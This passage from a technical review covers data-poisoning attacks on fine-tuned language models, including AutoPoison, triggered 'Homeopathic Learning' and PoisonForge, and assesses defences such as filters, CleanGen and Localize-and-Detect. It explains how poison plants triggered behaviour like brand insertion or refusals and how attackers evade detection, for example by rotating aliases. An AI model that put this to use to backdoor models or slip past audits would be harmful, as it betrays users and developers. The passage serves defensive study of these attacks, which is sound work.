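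Clean data can even strengthen a triggered attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

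Their explanation is that number lists and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so training links German to the lists, which ordinary conversations do not contain. The clean lists break that link and leave the name as the only explanation. In a simple regression model of this, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q n*<sub>c</sub>)),

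where *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

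Clarke and colleagues still needed about 500 poisoned lists to produce the effect, even with 100,000 clean ones. The German answers fell back to zero when general instruction data replaced all the clean lists, and also when the names were removed from every prompt. The version without names is the closest to AutoPoison, because nothing in it separates poisoned prompts from clean ones.

Attacks on a single topic or task fall in between. The topic or task acts as a trigger, so clean examples of the same task should dilute the poison, but other clean data should have little effect. If so, the poison ratio within the task is what matters, and none of the headline percentages give it. The main experiments by Yan and colleagues and in *PoisonForge* kept the amount of clean data roughly fixed, so it is still unclear whether 10 poisoned poems would work among 100,000 clean examples.

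## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

A curator can look for AutoPoison's poisoned examples before training, and a tester can look for odd behaviour in the finished model. Shu and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy at both points, based on text-quality scores and benchmark results. They did not try to filter out the poisoned examples, and left that to future work.

### How ordinary the poisoned examples look

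Shu and colleagues scored the 5,200 poisoned examples on three measures. The first was perplexity, which they computed with the chatbot Vicuna-7B. For a text of *T* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens)),

so a perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Coherence is the cosine similarity between the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the instruction and the response, and it is higher when they concern the same subject. MAUVE compares a whole set of answers with the set of original answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two sets have the same distribution.

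| Training answers | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand, hand-crafted | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Refusal, hand-crafted | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

AutoPoison has the lower perplexity in both attacks. Its refusals are slightly easier to predict than the clean answers, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would tend to delete clean examples first.

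For brand mentions, though, the crude insertions did better on coherence and MAUVE. They only add the words "at McDonald's" to the original answer, whereas the oracle writes a new answer that has to include the brand. Checking for fluency would catch more of the insertions, while checking for relevance might catch more of AutoPoison's answers. The hand-crafted refusals were a weak baseline, since a search for duplicate responses would find all of them at once.

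A curator cannot work out from these averages how many poisoned examples a filter would catch, because that depends on how much the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap. MAUVE also cannot score individual examples.

Shu and colleagues also had language models grade the oracle's answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions for chatbots. GPT-4 gave clean answers an average of 8.07 out of 10, answers with the brand 7.95, and refusals 4.36. GPT-3.5-turbo gave clean answers and refusals closer scores, 8.93 and 6.71.

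They conclude that the attack remains stealthy, because the scores of clean answers vary too and a real dataset would contain far more clean examples than poisoned ones. This is convincing for the brand mentions but much less so for the refusals. GPT-4's average scores for clean answers and refusals differ by more than the standard deviation of either group (3.09 and 3.31). If the scores followed bell curves, a clean answer would outscore a refusal about four times in five. A curator could also ask GPT-4 whether an answer refuses a harmless request, which would probably work better than asking for a general grade.

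The brand attack has a different weakness, which none of these scores measures. At a 1% poison ratio, the dataset contains up to 520 answers that mention McDonald's, many in reply to questions unrelated to food. A curator who compared word counts with those of another instruction dataset would probably find the name among the most overrepresented words. The invented "Snake Emporium", which worked best in the 2023 experiments, should be even easier to find because it would hardly appear anywhere else. Hundreds of copies of one YouTube link should stand out for the same reason.

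### What a filter would leave behind

The closest tests of actual filters used attacks other than AutoPoison, and the filters performed poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples meant to extract proprietary data and written to look like ordinary examples from the relevant field. It tested three anomaly detectors, each applied to the instructions, the responses and the two together, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of these configurations detected no poisoned examples.

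*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) concerns poison that teaches a model to refuse, which is closer to AutoPoison. Here the filter removed the training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns clean examples faster than poisoned ones. With 1% poison among 10,000 examples, discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have. The paper attributes this to refusals being easier to learn than full answers, which is consistent with the low perplexity of AutoPoison's refusals.

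Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that judges and word-frequency checks stop standard poisoning attacks, but that a subtler attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

When poison is rare, even a fairly good filter can remove far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose that a dataset of 52,000 examples contains 520 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches 80% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples. (These rates are invented for illustration.) The filter would catch 416 poisoned examples and miss 104. It would also remove 2,574 of the 51,480 clean examples, so only about one in seven of the examples it removed would be poisoned.

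Losing 5% of the clean data does little harm if the losses are random, but they might not be. A filter that looks for refusals would also delete legitimate ones, and a model trained on the remaining data might be too willing to help with dangerous requests.

Whether the remaining 104 examples matter depends on the attack. They would make up about 0.2% of the filtered dataset, well below the lowest ratio that Shu and colleagues tested, and thousands of clean answers to similar questions would counteract them. But if all 104 concerned Joe Biden, they could still strongly affect the model's answers about him, since Yan and colleagues used only 52 examples to make about 40% of a model's answers about him negative.

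After running the filter, a curator who read through the 2,990 flagged examples would see McDonald's again and again, and could then search the rest of the dataset for the name. This would probably find nearly all of the 104. Refusals with varied wording are harder to search for, although stock phrases such as "as an AI" would help.

### What a tester would notice

Shu and colleagues tested the poisoned OPT-1.3B models on three benchmarks and found almost no change. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out true statements, the clean model scored 0.252 on one of the two standard measures, and the AutoPoison models scored between 0.252 and 0.264. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, the clean model got 25.39% right, and both AutoPoison models, trained with 10% poison, got 25.36%.

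The MMLU result is very weak evidence about stealth. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that is already guessing has no knowledge for the poison to damage.

MT-Bench has a similar problem. GPT-4 gave the clean model an average of 2.03 out of 10 and each of the AutoPoison models 2.14, so the model poisoned to refuse harmless requests scored slightly higher than the clean one. At the refusal rates of the 2023 experiments, the poisoned model would have refused only about two of the 80 questions. A couple of refusals would be hard to detect with scores this low and standard deviations above 1.

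The same dilution affects the models' text-quality scores. At 10% poison, the perplexity of OPT-6.7B's answers rose from 2.55 to 2.78 in the brand attack and 2.88 in the refusal attack, while coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.66 and 0.65, respectively. These are averages over all the test answers, most of which contained neither the brand nor a refusal. They support the claim that poisoning did not affect the model's general fluency, but they are weak evidence of whether a user would notice the changed answers.

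*PoisonForge* provides better evidence on benchmarks, because its 12 models originally scored high enough for a drop to show. Their original MMLU scores ranged from 56.9% to 81.7%. Across MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, the average difference between an original model and its poisoned version was 1.0 percentage point, and the largest was a gain of 3.4 points. Standard benchmarks do seem to miss this kind of poisoning, as expected, since a multiple-choice answer has no room for an advertisement.

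Reading ordinary answers is a more promising test, at least for an attack without a trigger. If a model mentions McDonald's in 6% of its answers, the chance that 50 answers to random questions contain no mention is 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%. At a rate of 1% the chance is about 60%, so a tester would need several hundred answers to be reasonably sure of seeing one. The refusals in the 2026 reproduction, at around 25%, would probably appear within the first ten answers. A tester might overlook a single mention of McDonald's but would probably become suspicious after three or four.

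For this reason, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* ranks AutoPoison as less stealthy than the other two instruction-data poisoning attacks it compared, Virtual Prompt Injection and an attack triggered by a long Shakespearean quotation. A tester who never asked about Python would almost certainly miss the extra line of code that Virtual Prompt Injection inserts. The ranking reflects how widely each behaviour spreads, and the survey did not test whether people would recognise it as an attack.

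### Changing how the model trains or writes

One possible defence is to compute the training loss on the instruction as well as the response, which requires only a small change to the code. Developers often use the response alone, −log *P*(*r* | *p*), so that the model learns to answer instructions and not to write them. Including the instruction adds −log *P*(*p*). *PoisonForge* compared the two options on three models and its poem task, and found that including the instruction reduced the average attack success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

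The suggested explanation is that the instructions, which contain no poison, dilute the attack because the model spends part of each update learning them. But the benefit varied widely between models: attack success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B and only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The comparison also measured only attack success. If the change weakens everything the model learns from responses, it may slow legitimate training too, which a developer would want to check before adopting it.

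Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, proposed a defence that works while the model is generating text. It needs a second model, called the reference model, which can be weaker than the suspect one. The reference model may even contain poison, provided that it comes from a different attacker. The method has four steps:

1. The suspect model generates the next four tokens.
2. The reference model computes its own probability for each of those tokens, given the text before it.
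3. The software divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's, which gives a suspicion score *s* = *P*/*P*<sub>ref</sub> for each token.
4. If a score reaches 20, the software discards that token and any after it, inserts a token from the reference model, and lets the suspect model continue from there.

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token that the reference model gives more than a 5% chance. It therefore leaves most ordinary prose unchanged. It does replace a brand name in an answer about geometry, because only the poisoned model gives the name a high probability. In one example, a poisoned model defined a polygon and then mentioned the golden arches of the McDonald's logo. With CleanGen, the answer no longer mentioned the logo, but the new definition wrongly allowed polygons to have curves.

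CleanGen reduced brand mentions from 20% of answers to zero. The model's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.10 to 6.09, and generating each token took about 1.2 times as long. The result held when Li and colleagues varied the threshold from 5 to 50.

The starting rate of 20% is more than three times the 2023 peak, probably because Li and colleagues trained their model differently. They poisoned 10% of the same 52,000 examples, but they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA at five times the original learning rate. They also updated the model after every example instead of every 128, which made about 156,000 updates, compared with about 1,200 in the original setup. So CleanGen worked against what looks like a stronger version of the brand attack. The paper describes all its attacks as having triggers, which is wrong for AutoPoison, but CleanGen does not rely on a trigger. Li and colleagues did not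 test the refusal attack, which could be harder to stop because refusals consist of common words and the reference model may have learned to refuse some requests itself.

Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data is much simpler than CleanGen and worked just as well against AutoPoison. When Li and colleagues used 2,000 clean examples, brand mentions also fell to zero and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, to 6.15. Clean fine-tuning only reduced the success rate of the Biden attack from 35% to 26%, whereas CleanGen reduced it to 2%. This fits the earlier argument about clean data, since few ordinary examples are about Biden. A short round of clean fine-tuning may be enough for someone worried only about AutoPoison's original brand attack.

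### Comparing a model with its base

*Localize-and-Detect* is a method for finding poison aimed at one task when the auditor has neither the training data nor any idea of what the attacker wanted. The auditor needs query access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, and a list of tasks that might be the target. The experiments used 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

The method begins by narrowing down the list. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and at each position the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token, *p* and *q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

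*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *D* is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The auditor averages *D* over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

A high score does not prove poisoning, because harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too. The auditor therefore samples responses from both models on the three remaining tasks, usually 90 from each model per task. The software searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses, never appear in the base model's, and include at least one word that wasn't in the prompt. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the responses on a task, the method reports the model as poisoned and names the task.

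The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Many of the attacks had hardly worked. In 53 of the models, the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task, and the method correctly reported 45 of those. It named the wrong task for one poisoned model. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, which often used the harmless phrase "make sure".

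The method needs the base model to keep false alarms this low. When the experimenters gave it the correct task but removed the comparison with the base model's responses, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raised at least one false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean ones. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model of unknown origin may not be able to make that comparison.

The method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models when the target task was not on its task list. An attacker can also evade the search for repeated strings by rotating among several names for the same thing. One attack that used five aliases kept its success rate above 60%, and no single alias reached the threshold.

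The 60% threshold is far too high to catch AutoPoison's original brand attack, since a model that mentions McDonald's in 6% of its answers would do so in about five of 90 responses. Lowering the threshold to 6% would not help, because harmless strings can recur far more often than that. The clean model that the method wrongly flagged used "make sure" in 74% of its responses on one task. An auditor would do better to pool thousands of answers to varied questions and compare the two models' word counts, since the base model would presumably mention McDonald's very rarely.
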